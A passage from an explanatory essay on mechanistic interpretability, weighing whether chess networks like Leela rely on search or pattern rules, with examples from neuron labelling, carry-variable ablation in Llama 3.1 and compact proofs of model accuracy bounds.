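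The paper supports its account by classifying individual neurons. For example, it labels one neuron in layer 30 as responding to results from 4 to 6 and to results that match the pattern "005". The labels fit some of the ten numbers that this neuron makes most likely, such as 5, 05 and 005, but not others, such as 948, 891 and 349.

Another result seems to fit this account. Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, gets 99.1% of two-digit additions right. Earlier researchers used rotations to look for a variable that represents the carried 1, but didn't find it. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues found such a variable with their more flexible recoding. But when they erased the two dimensions it used, accuracy fell only to 98.8%, so the model apparently didn't need them. Sutter and colleagues caution that a model can sometimes compensate for the loss of a component.

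However, the missing variable doesn't prove that the model never carries, because the model could represent the carried one non-linearly or in another place. A neuron that responds to results from 4 to 6 explains only part of the calculation, because something earlier in the model must have narrowed the result to that range. The dispute about how Leela gets its information about h4 is similar.

To show that small rules are enough, researchers would have to run the labelled rules without the rest of the model and compare their answers with the full model's, including the wrong ones. A similar study of Leela would be much larger. It would have to identify the patterns behind difficult sacrifices, show how their conditions combine, and predict which unfamiliar exceptions the network misses. Addition also doesn't require comparing possible futures, so success there would show that a network can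 add without one general procedure, but not that a network can play strong chess without search.

### What a proof could guarantee

A mathematical proof can cover every position in a defined set, whereas a test covers only a sample. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a method called compact proofs, in which a program takes a network's parameters and an explanation of how it works, and calculates a minimum accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. A better explanation should give a higher guaranteed accuracy with less computation.

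Gross and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using small transformers that pick the largest number in a list. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. Running the network on all of them would prove its exact accuracy without explaining how it works.

Suppose instead the explanation is that the network attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. For each possible largest number, the program can then calculate how much the smaller ones could interfere in the worst case, so it no longer has to check every list. Gross and colleagues found that greater understanding of the network led to shorter proofs, and that explanations closer to what the network does gave tighter guarantees.

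Such a proof could show that search contributes little in chess. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a network solves 95% of a defined set of hard puzzles, and a proof based on a pattern explanation guarantees that it solves at least 94% whatever the unexplained parts of the network do. Those parts, including any search they contain, would then be needed for at most 1% of the puzzles. This would strongly support a claim like p.b.'s, but it wouldn't prove that no search exists, because the network could still search in the remaining puzzles, or search in the others without needing to.

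Nobody is close to such a proof for Leela. The networks in the study had only one layer of attention and none of the small sub-networks that Leela has. Even for these networks, the researchers could not shorten one part of the proof much. They say the main obstacle is small errors with no apparent structure, which add up as the proof proceeds.

Suppose the right move leads by 3 points, and a hundred unexplained components can each change that lead by up to 0.1. In the worst case they all reduce it, by 10 points in total, so the proof can't guarantee that the right move stays ahead. If their effects were random and independent, they would largely cancel out, and the total change would typically be around 1 point or less.

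For this reason, Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace the worst case with a typical case. That would make proofs for larger networks more practical, but it would weaken them as evidence against search. The components of a hidden search would all push towards the same move in exactly the positions where the search mattered, so they wouldn't act like random noise.
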